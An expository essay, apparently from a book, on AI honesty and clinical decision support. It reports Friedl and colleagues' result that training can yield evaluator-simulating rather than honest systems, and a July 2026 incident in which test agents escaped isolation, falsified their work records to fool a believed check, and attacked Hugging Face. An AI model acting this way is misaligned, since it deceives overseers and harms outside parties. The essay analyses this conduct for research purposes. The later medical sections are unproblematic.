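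In one example from AI safety research, a system reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature because the reports include it, but the reports don't record whether the sun was shining. The system may be able to infer this from the other measurements, perhaps better than the developers can, but they have no way to check its answer.

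Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the system's best guess. Let *o* be what the system observes and let Pr_A be the probabilities in its own model of the world. An answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

for every alternative *y*′. A football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore their accurate report and make the wrong call. He is honest but not truthful.

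This definition of honesty leaves out how sure the system is. If the system gives sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.35 and fog 0.25, the honest answer is "sun", even though the system gives that answer a 60% chance of being false. The doctor who treats at a 15% probability of disease would honestly answer "no disease". Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could ask for a credence instead, which would require a different definition of honesty.

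Another of their examples, a system that judges whether computer code is correct, shows their impossibility result most clearly. A human engineer checks the system's answers and rewards the ones she agrees with. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces of code in training and she judges all of them correctly. An honest system, which reports whether the code has a fault, gets 1,000 rewards. So does what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which reports whether the engineer would find a fault. The training rewards therefore don't favour either system. The two systems differ only on code with a fault too subtle for her to notice, where the honest system reports the fault and the evaluation simulator reports that the code is fine.

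If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the simulator gets more rewards than the honest system. Suppose she always overlooks one kind of fault, which occurs in 30 of the 1,000 pieces. The honest system gets 970 rewards and the simulator still gets 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case every system that performs as well as possible is a simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a system can't learn to predict them.

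The main theorem concerns the better case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It assumes that the feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, and that the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. Under those conditions, training may produce the simulator, so no such method can guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. These two assumptions make honesty easier to define and achieve, so dropping them would probably not make a guarantee possible.

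The most questionable assumption is indifference, since real training methods tend to find some solutions more readily than others. They might find the honest one first, perhaps because it is simpler than a model of an engineer's blind spots, but nobody has shown that they do. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that use evidence from inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. The truth probes described earlier are an attempt to use such evidence, but they may detect what people commonly believe instead of what is true, which is much the same ambiguity as in the theorem.

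### Systems that only predict

Some researchers hope to avoid dishonest agents by building systems that predict without pursuing goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers treating language models as such systems. If a model only predicts what text would appear in given circumstances, a user can describe circumstances in which useful text would appear. For example, she might give the model the title page of a future paper that solves a problem in AI safety and let it predict the rest.

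A perfect predictor could still be dangerous. For example, a user might ask a model to predict a future research paper. By that paper's date, AI systems might be writing most research, and some of them might try to mislead their readers. An accurate prediction of such a paper would include the misleading parts, so the user would receive harmful text even though the model would not be trying to deceive anyone. Predictions can also change what they predict, which is a problem in medicine too.

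The proposal dates from a time when many people used language models with little or no training by reward. It best fits a model before post-training, since log loss penalises only bad predictions of text. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish predicting, or anticipating what one will observe, from steering, or finding actions that bring about a chosen outcome. Someone driving to an airport does both when she expects heavy traffic on one road and takes another. Two good drivers with the same information will tend to agree about the traffic but may be going to different places. Similarly, we can infer little about where a system will steer from the accuracy of its predictions.

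Training by reward makes a system steer, at least in the sense that it makes outputs that led to high scores more likely. An agent rewarded for making a program pass its tests may learn to write correct programs or to alter the tests. To do either well, it has to predict the test results. An agent can therefore predict accurately and still give its users false information, because the reward depends on the results of its actions, not on the accuracy of its reports.

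*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately returning to systems built for prediction. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit probabilities. It would not pursue goals in the world. Developers could also use it to check an agent's proposed actions and block any whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

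Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Removing a system's goals would remove one motive for lying, but the system that judges code could become an evaluation simulator without having any goal beyond giving the answers that training rewarded. It would then be very good at predicting which claims people would accept, rather than which claims are true. To avoid this, Scientist AI's designers would have to train it to distinguish between the two. If a developer then connects its answers to an agent, the combined system steers, even if one part only predicts.

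### When the words suggest too much

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applies McDermott's complaint about wishful names to his own field. In *Dreams of AI alignment: The danger of suggestive names* (2024), he criticises arguments that rely on the ordinary associations of technical words such as "reward". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that determines how the training program changes the weights. The word suggests something a system enjoys and will try to get more of, but that claim needs separate evidence. A system trained with rewards for completed sales might pursue sales, follow habits that led to sales in training, or try to obtain the reward signal itself. Its behaviour in new situations would depend on which of these it had learned to do.

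*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers would reject, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Enthusiastic researchers reported striking examples of apes combining signs. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee named Nim, later concluded from video recordings that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues think some researchers studying scheming likewise rely too much on anecdotes, lack proper controls and read human motives into their results.

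In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) find that researchers are increasingly describing language models in human terms, and argue that assumptions taken from people can limit how researchers build and test these systems. For example, a researcher who thinks of a wrong answer as a lie may look for a motive before checking whether rewording the prompt slightly would have produced a different answer.

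The main reply, from Dennett, is that attributing beliefs and goals is justified when it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. By this standard, someone who writes that a model "wants to please its developers" should be able to describe something it will do that a habit of agreeing would not produce. False beliefs are especially useful for testing such claims. If a person looks for her keys in the drawer where they are, an observer could predict that from the location of the keys alone. But if she looks there after someone has moved them, the observer needs to know where she thinks they are.

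### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

One such case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into software through a specified weakness and retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate, and they published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

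Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As the investigators understand it, the agents could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how they had obtained it. But the task instructions ruled out getting the flag this way, and a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to expect that a scorer would read the records of their work. They spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check. They called an agent "poisoned" if the calculated flag had already appeared in its record, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag. They also found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear signs of this.

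The scoring program performed no such check, so it can't explain this behaviour. The behaviour makes sense if the agents represented a check that didn't exist and acted as if it did. That is good evidence for a belief in the sense that interpretationists and many functionalists use, and it comes from what the agents did as well as from their use of words such as "scorer" in their reasoning. It doesn't show that the agents felt anything. It also doesn't show that each of them formed the belief independently, because they were reading one another's messages.

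The evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face is weaker. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, describes them as breaking in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly after information about how the scorer worked. The researchers had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when joining peaked, and each could receive several labels.

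| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident, assigned the labels from the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning may omit or misdescribe what led to an action. The model also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was labelling, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, the agents' work before the attack supports the same conclusion about the scorer. Some had set up scripts to message the board when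 the scorer ran, which would reveal how the scorer worked but not how to solve a task.

News coverage emphasized agents that "sacrificed" themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher on "rational sacrifice" for the greater good, and a METR employee who called the agents a "mini-society". Some agents did end their own attempts in order to give others information. One of them had a large remaining budget but considered itself poisoned, so by its own estimate it was giving up very little. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented the scripts for observing the scorer, deleted its own script before submitting because the script might spoil its chance of passing. The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", but describing what they gave up and what they expected to keep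 is more informative.

Training may also explain the cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, so they may have followed requests on the board much as they would follow a user's instructions. To help separate this explanation from a shared interest in passing, researchers could convince new agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that cooperated in order to pass should then submit the calculated flag and stop, while agents with a trained habit of helping should keep answering requests. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the research model that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

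## What the differences mean for clinical decision support

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician a risk estimate, diagnosis or recommendation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on their own mistaken ideas about the scorer, but in a hospital a person usually decides how to act on a system's output. The clinician has to combine that output with what she already believes, and she can do this well only if she knows what the software's number refers to.

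### What a risk of 20% means

Suppose a program uses entries in a hospital patient's medical record, such as her age, temperature and blood count, to estimate a 20% risk that she has pneumonia. If the program is calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with this score have pneumonia. A good program's estimate is also close to the share of pneumonia cases in a narrower group, the patients whose recorded values match hers.

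That frequency depends on which values the program uses. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who match her in age, temperature and blood count, 20 have pneumonia, including 14 of the 40 smokers and 6 of the 60 non-smokers. A program that ignores smoking gives all 100 patients a risk of 20%, while one that uses it gives the smokers 35% and the non-smokers 10%. Both programs are calibrated, yet they give her different risks, so neither number is the only correct one for her.

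Her doctor's credence is about this one woman. The doctor can base it on anything she notices, including things nobody records, such as how hard her patient works to finish a sentence. But the doctor may have seen only a few dozen similar patients, while the program's developers had records of thousands.

Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that statistics about a population can't provide the "categorical certainty" that decisions about one patient often demand. They imagine a program that detects 95% of pneumonias on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90% of patients who don't have the disease. They point out that when the program flags a patient, the doctor can't tell whether the flag is an error. She can still work out how likely an error is. If 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the program flags 190 of them and 80 of the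 800 others, so a flagged patient has a 190/270, or about 70%, chance of having it. Doctors rarely get certainty from any source, and a doctor who acts when the probability exceeds 10% doesn't need it here.

Toma and Yusupov have a stronger point about patients who differ from those a program learned from. They cite classifiers that were trained on patients of mixed ages and wrongly flagged healthy children's wrists, because growing bones look different on an X-ray. A child's score would look as precise as an adult's, so a clinician couldn't spot the problem from the number alone.

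### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the doctor listens to the woman's chest and hears crackles, which are three times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. This figure of 3 is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so the crackles raise the odds to 3 to 4, and

3 / (3 + 4) = 43%.

This is correct only if the program didn't already use the crackles. If a nurse heard them an hour earlier and typed them into the record, and the program uses nurses' notes, the 20% may already include them. If it does, the right answer is still 20%, and a doctor who moves to 43% has counted the crackles twice. The overlap can also be partial. For example, the program may have used the woman's low oxygen level, which tends to occur with crackles. If crackles are only 1.5 times as likely with pneumonia as without it among patients whose oxygen is equally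 low, the doctor should raise the estimate to 27%.

Some hospitals use a risk score that can lead a doctor to count a nurse's concern twice. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians who worked with CONCERN, a program that shows a green, yellow or red circle for a patient's risk of suddenly getting worse. CONCERN uses the changes in how nurses keep records when they are worried. Its inputs include what nurses write and how often, and how often they check vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. A worried nurse's records may therefore turn the circle red. If a doctor hears her concern and then sees the red circle, he may take them for two separate warnings.

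The circle can still be useful to a doctor who hasn't spoken to the nurse, or who would have ignored her. But the interviews suggest that clinicians sometimes treat it as independent of their own observations. They trusted CONCERN more when it agreed with their impression of a patient, and several trusted it less when it didn't. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the score partly depends on the judgement it agrees with. Clinicians can click on the circle to see which kinds of record produced it and check whether they overlap with their own observations.

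### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how doctors combine the two kinds of information. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past cases. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and recommended whether to treat or follow up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results, and whether they saw probabilities from an AI program that had learned from about 224,000 X-rays. The program used only the image.

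In the most demanding version, 33 radiologists read each of 60 patient cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The researchers could compare each radiologist's probabilities for the same patient with and without AI.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Those five could share a mistake, but the results held up under several other ways of setting the standard. By this measure, the program was better than 78% of the radiologists. When comparing a random patient who had a condition with a random patient who didn't, the program gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time, a figure called the AUC. An ideal combination of radiologist and program would have reached an AUC of 88%.

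When radiologists saw the program's probabilities, the average distance between their own probabilities and the program's fell by 18%, but they did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The program's probabilities made radiologists more accurate on some cases and less accurate on others, and these effects cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the program gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also got worse on cases where, without AI, they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

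More information can't make an ideal Bayesian's decisions worse on average, because she gives it only the weight it deserves. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to their probabilities:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the program's output) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

An ideal Bayesian has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what she has already seen. The radiologists instead gave the program's output too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

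Automation neglect alone would waste some of the benefit of AI but never make a decision worse. Decisions get worse when radiologists ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the program's. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the probability at 60% (odds of 1.5). The program gives 40%. Compared with the starting rate of 10%, that looks like strong evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 6. But if the program usually gives much more than 40% for hazy patches like this one when the condition is present, its 40% is mild evidence against the condition, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 0.5.

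The correct odds are 0.75, a probability of 43%. A radiologist who allows for the overlap but gives the program half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5) arrives at 51%, which moves in the right direction but not far enough. One who gives it half weight and ignores the overlap multiplies her odds by the square root of 6 and arrives at 79%, so she becomes more confident when she should have become less so.

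Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists violated Bayes' rule or followed it with a wrong idea of how the program works. The second is quite possible because, although the radiologists had passed a comprehension test and seen 50 example cases with the program's output, 50 cases are few for learning how its errors relate to their own. Some participants could earn a bonus under a proper scoring rule, but this made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the problem.

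The researchers conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the program alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the program's output. This conclusion is based on how the radiologists in the study used that output. If they combined it correctly with their own information, many more cases should go to both.

A later analysis of the same data suggests that radiologists benefit more from AI when they know their own limits. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at 15 findings and counted a radiologist as correct if her probability fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate on their own, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy tended to gain more, by about half a percentage point for each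 standard deviation in this measure.

The effect is small, and Martin did not find it with every measure. Someone who is overconfident on half her cases and underconfident on the rest can have the right average confidence, and so score perfectly on Martin's measure. With a stricter measure, which compares confidence and accuracy separately at each level of confidence, the link was weaker and could easily be due to chance. The data also can't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make AI more useful to her.

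### Overruling the software

In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* (Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues, 2024), doctors improved with a program's help, though less than they could have. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat, and a common procedure to correct it works less well once the condition has lasted more than a year. Ten cardiologists judged whether each of 44 patients had had the condition for more than a year, then judged again after seeing the program's prediction and how much each measurement had contributed to it. Their average accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.6%. Another ten cardiologists, who were first told how badly the first group had done, improved from 59.8% to 68.2%.

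The program was right about 81.8% of the patients, so both groups would have done better by copying it. After seeing its predictions, the first group still disagreed with it in 17.3% of answers and the second in 20.9%. Because exactly one side is right in any disagreement on a yes-or-no question, the averages imply that the program was right in about four fifths of the disagreements in each group. Telling the second group how often cardiologists get this wrong did not make them defer more.

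The study doesn't show that cardiologists should always defer to the program. All the patients came from one hospital, and no group answered twice without the program, so some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time. Shimoo and colleagues also had to exclude 39 patients because nobody could establish how long they had been ill. Cardiologists would most want a prediction for these patients, but the program's accuracy on them is unknown.

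Doctors may defer more as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected about half and others almost none. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate didn't change.

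The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Toma and Yusupov warn of the second possibility, which they call cognitive surrender, but they argue for it on general grounds and don't measure it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the flags that radiologists stopped rejecting were correct. The unchanged death rate is reassuring, though deaths are a crude measure of misread scans.

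There is less evidence about language models as assistants. Toma and Yusupov cite a randomised trial in which access to one did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The X-ray program always gives the same probability for the same image, but the probability a language model writes can change when someone repeats the question. In Yamin's diagnosis experiments, that probability also left out information that influenced the model's decisions, so a doctor relying on it would miss that information.

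### Self-fulfilling predictions

If a doctor uses a program's score to decide whom to treat, the score affects her patients' outcomes, so comparing it with those outcomes may not be a fair test. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a program can harm patients and look more accurate as a result.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to reserve it for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Researchers use past records to build a program that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether a patient will survive six months. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing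 ones.

As an invented example, take 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the past, all received radiotherapy, and 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. The program therefore gives the two groups survival probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the hospital now treats only patients above 50%. Suppose that without radiotherapy, only 20 of the fast group survive six months.

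| | Everyone receives radiotherapy | Only patients above 50% receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC of the program | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, yet the program's AUC has improved because the patients it ranked lower now do worse than before. A committee monitoring the AUC would conclude that the program was working well.

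In this example, a calibration check would reveal a change, since the program gives the fast group a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survive. But the committee could misread this as a sign that the program's estimates were too high, and have it retrained on the new records. The program would then give the fast group 20% and be calibrated, but the hospital would have even more reason to withhold a treatment that works.

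Conversely, a program that helps prevent heart attacks can appear to perform worse because it helps. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use the program's scores to start treating the first group, and its rate falls to 10%. The scores then no longer distinguish people who have heart attacks from people who don't, so the program's AUC falls to 0.5, the level of chance. Someone might then withdraw the program for poor performance.

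Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of that case, some programs harmed patients while their AUC rose, even without extreme assumptions about how well the treatment works. The researchers also prove that a program calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it hasn't changed any outcome, because doctors either treat each group as before or have changed treatment only for patients for whom it makes no difference. Staying well calibrated, a virtue in a weather forecaster, is therefore a poor sign in a program meant to change outcomes.

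The hospital in the radiotherapy example misread the 40%. It was the chance of surviving *with* radiotherapy, since every patient in the records had received it. To decide whom to treat, the hospital needed to know each group's chance of survival both with and without it. Doctors often think about patients in this way, for example when they believe a patient will probably die soon unless treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend programs that estimate outcomes under each treatment. They think the best way to test any such program is a trial that gives it to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients with those of the other caregivers.

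### Tools that abstain

A program can also withhold a prediction that is likely to be wrong, but it needs some signal that separates its good answers from its bad ones. A language model's stated confidence is a weak signal, since it was high on medical exam questions even when the answers were wrong. Asking several models may not solve the problem either. Toma and Yusupov describe a test by Hong and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, interpreted a brain scan of a patient with a stroke. One model mistook a blocked blood vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. When the models graded one another's answers, they disagreed about what the scan showed. The test used a single scan, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

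*Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (Van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that predicts whether a person with a first episode of psychosis will be largely free of symptoms after four or ten weeks of medication, and abstains when it is too uncertain. To measure the tool's epistemic uncertainty, the researchers run its neural network many times with random parts switched off and check how much the results vary. They use this variation and the predicted probability to sort each patient into one of seven categories, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission".

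They tested four policies in six situations, which differed in how far ahead the tool predicted and how many weeks of data it had. The table gives the median for each policy.

| Which predictions the clinician uses | Patients who get a prediction | Accuracy for those patients |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% |
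| Only "definite" | 16% | 95% |

Among 100 patients, using every prediction would give 39 wrong ones. Using only the probable and definite predictions would reduce that to about 7, but 52 patients would get no prediction. Using only the definite ones would give about one wrong prediction and leave 84 patients without any.

These figures are promising but uncertain. For the ten-week predictions, the researchers had only 72 patients, so the "definite" group contained about 11 to 15 people. All the patients began on the same drug, and nobody had tested the tool on patients from outside the original study. The tool also added little when it had to make a prediction for everyone. Of the 371 people who completed the first four weeks, 250 were in remission, so always predicting remission would have been right 67% of the time. The tool's accuracy was 65% with information from the first visit and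 69% after another week.

A tool that abstains also changes the doctor's work. Toma and Yusupov argue that if programs take the routine cases, clinicians will be left with the hardest ones and lose the practice that easier cases give them. With van Opstal's tool, a psychiatrist would have to judge the patients in the "unsure" category without its help. She may have information about them that the tool lacks, but the same patients may be hard for her to judge too. The study didn't compare the tool with psychiatrists.

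### Adopting a program's uncertainty

When a tool marks a patient "unsure", someone has to decide what to do. Bird, Williamson and Leonelli (2023), in *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI*, argue that anyone who acts on a system's uncertainty adopts it as their own. They start from a principle in decision theory that a person can justify a decision only with probabilities from "you or an expert you trust". Developers therefore owe users an explanation of what a system's probabilities mean, so that users can decide whether to adopt them.

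The developers of a decision support system often couldn't say what its probabilities mean. Bird and colleagues describe a network that sorts cases into classes. If its developers choose the weights that best fit the data, the outputs estimate how often each class occurs among cases with identical features. If they instead start with a probability distribution over the weights and update it by Bayes' rule, the outputs represent the developers' uncertainty. A doctor who sees "20%" on a screen can't tell whether it is an estimated frequency or somebody's opinion, and may suppose that someone has measured a property of her patient.

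Bird and colleagues agree with the statistician Bruno de Finetti that every probability is a measure of somebody's belief. A reader may think instead that frequencies are facts about the world, which doctors can use without adopting anyone's opinion, just as they can use a thermometer reading. On either view, somebody has to judge that this patient belongs with the patients in the records, and the records can't show whether she does. The woman with crackles may have a rare immune condition that the program has no entry for. Anyone who uses 20% for her has judged, perhaps without noticing, that she belongs with those patients.

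This suggests that the developers should answer for the meaning of the number, because they know what data they used and what they trained the program to predict. A hospital that orders its staff to withhold radiotherapy when the program's probability is below 50% has adopted those probabilities for all its patients, and should answer for the consequences of the rule. A doctor who is free to depart from the score should answer for whether it suits her patient, but she can judge that only if she knows what the score takes into account. If nobody told her that it already includes the nurse's notes, it would be unfair to blame her for counting the crackles twice.

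Existing oversight covers only part of this. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically support a clinician instead of working alone. The clinician remains responsible for the decision, but the researchers' experiment shows that clinicians' decisions can get worse when they see a tool's output. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the FDA's principles for medical AI and a paper from the European Medicines Agency both call for monitoring tools after they come into use. Both documents focus on how well a tool predicts, and that focus would have missed the harm in the radiotherapy example. Schwartz and colleagues read the European Union's data protection law as effectively giving people a right to an explanation of any prediction based on their data, though lawyers disagree about how far that right extends. An explanation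 of how a program weighed a patient's age would not reveal which treatment the prediction assumed.

### What the output should state

In *Tasks as needs*, Lederman, Lederman and Verspoor (2022) argue that a single number is often the wrong thing to give a clinician. They discuss programs that predict from patients' notes which people with heart failure will be readmitted to hospital. A doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient wants to know why the patient might come back and what to do about it. Lederman and colleagues propose that the program search the notes for relevant facts, such as missed medicines or a lack of visitors, and show the doctor a tally of those for and against discharge.

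A display of the facts would help her see what the program had used. But a simple tally counts a trivial fact as heavily as a serious one, counts related facts separately, and doesn't give a probability she could compare with a decision threshold. It makes more sense to keep the probability and show the facts it is based on. For the woman with a 20% risk of pneumonia, a useful output might contain the following.

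| What to state | Example | What the doctor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults admitted to two city hospitals since 2022 | Discount the score for a patient unlike these, such as a child |
| Outcome | Pneumonia visible on a CT scan within two days of admission | Avoid reading the score as a risk of death, or of pneumonia next month |
| Treatment assumed | Usual care, with no antibiotics before the scan | Avoid mistaking a risk under one treatment for a risk under another |
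| Information used | Age, temperature, blood count and nurses' notes up to 8 a.m.; no chest examination by a doctor | Add only evidence that the score lacks |
| Kind of uncertainty | 20% in 3,000 similar patients, with little disagreement between versions of the program | Decide whether to trust the 20% or look for better evidence |

The last row matters because a score of 20% could also be based on only nine similar patients, with separately trained versions of the program giving anything from 5% to 45%. In that case, the doctor might rely mainly on her own judgement or ask a colleague. A word such as "unlikely" would hide how uncertain the score is.

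A doctor on a busy ward won't read five lines for every patient. CONCERN's design is a reasonable compromise, with the score on the patient list and the details one click away. The program could also show one of the details when it matters most, such as "includes crackles noted at 7 a.m." beside the 20% as the doctor types in what she has just heard.
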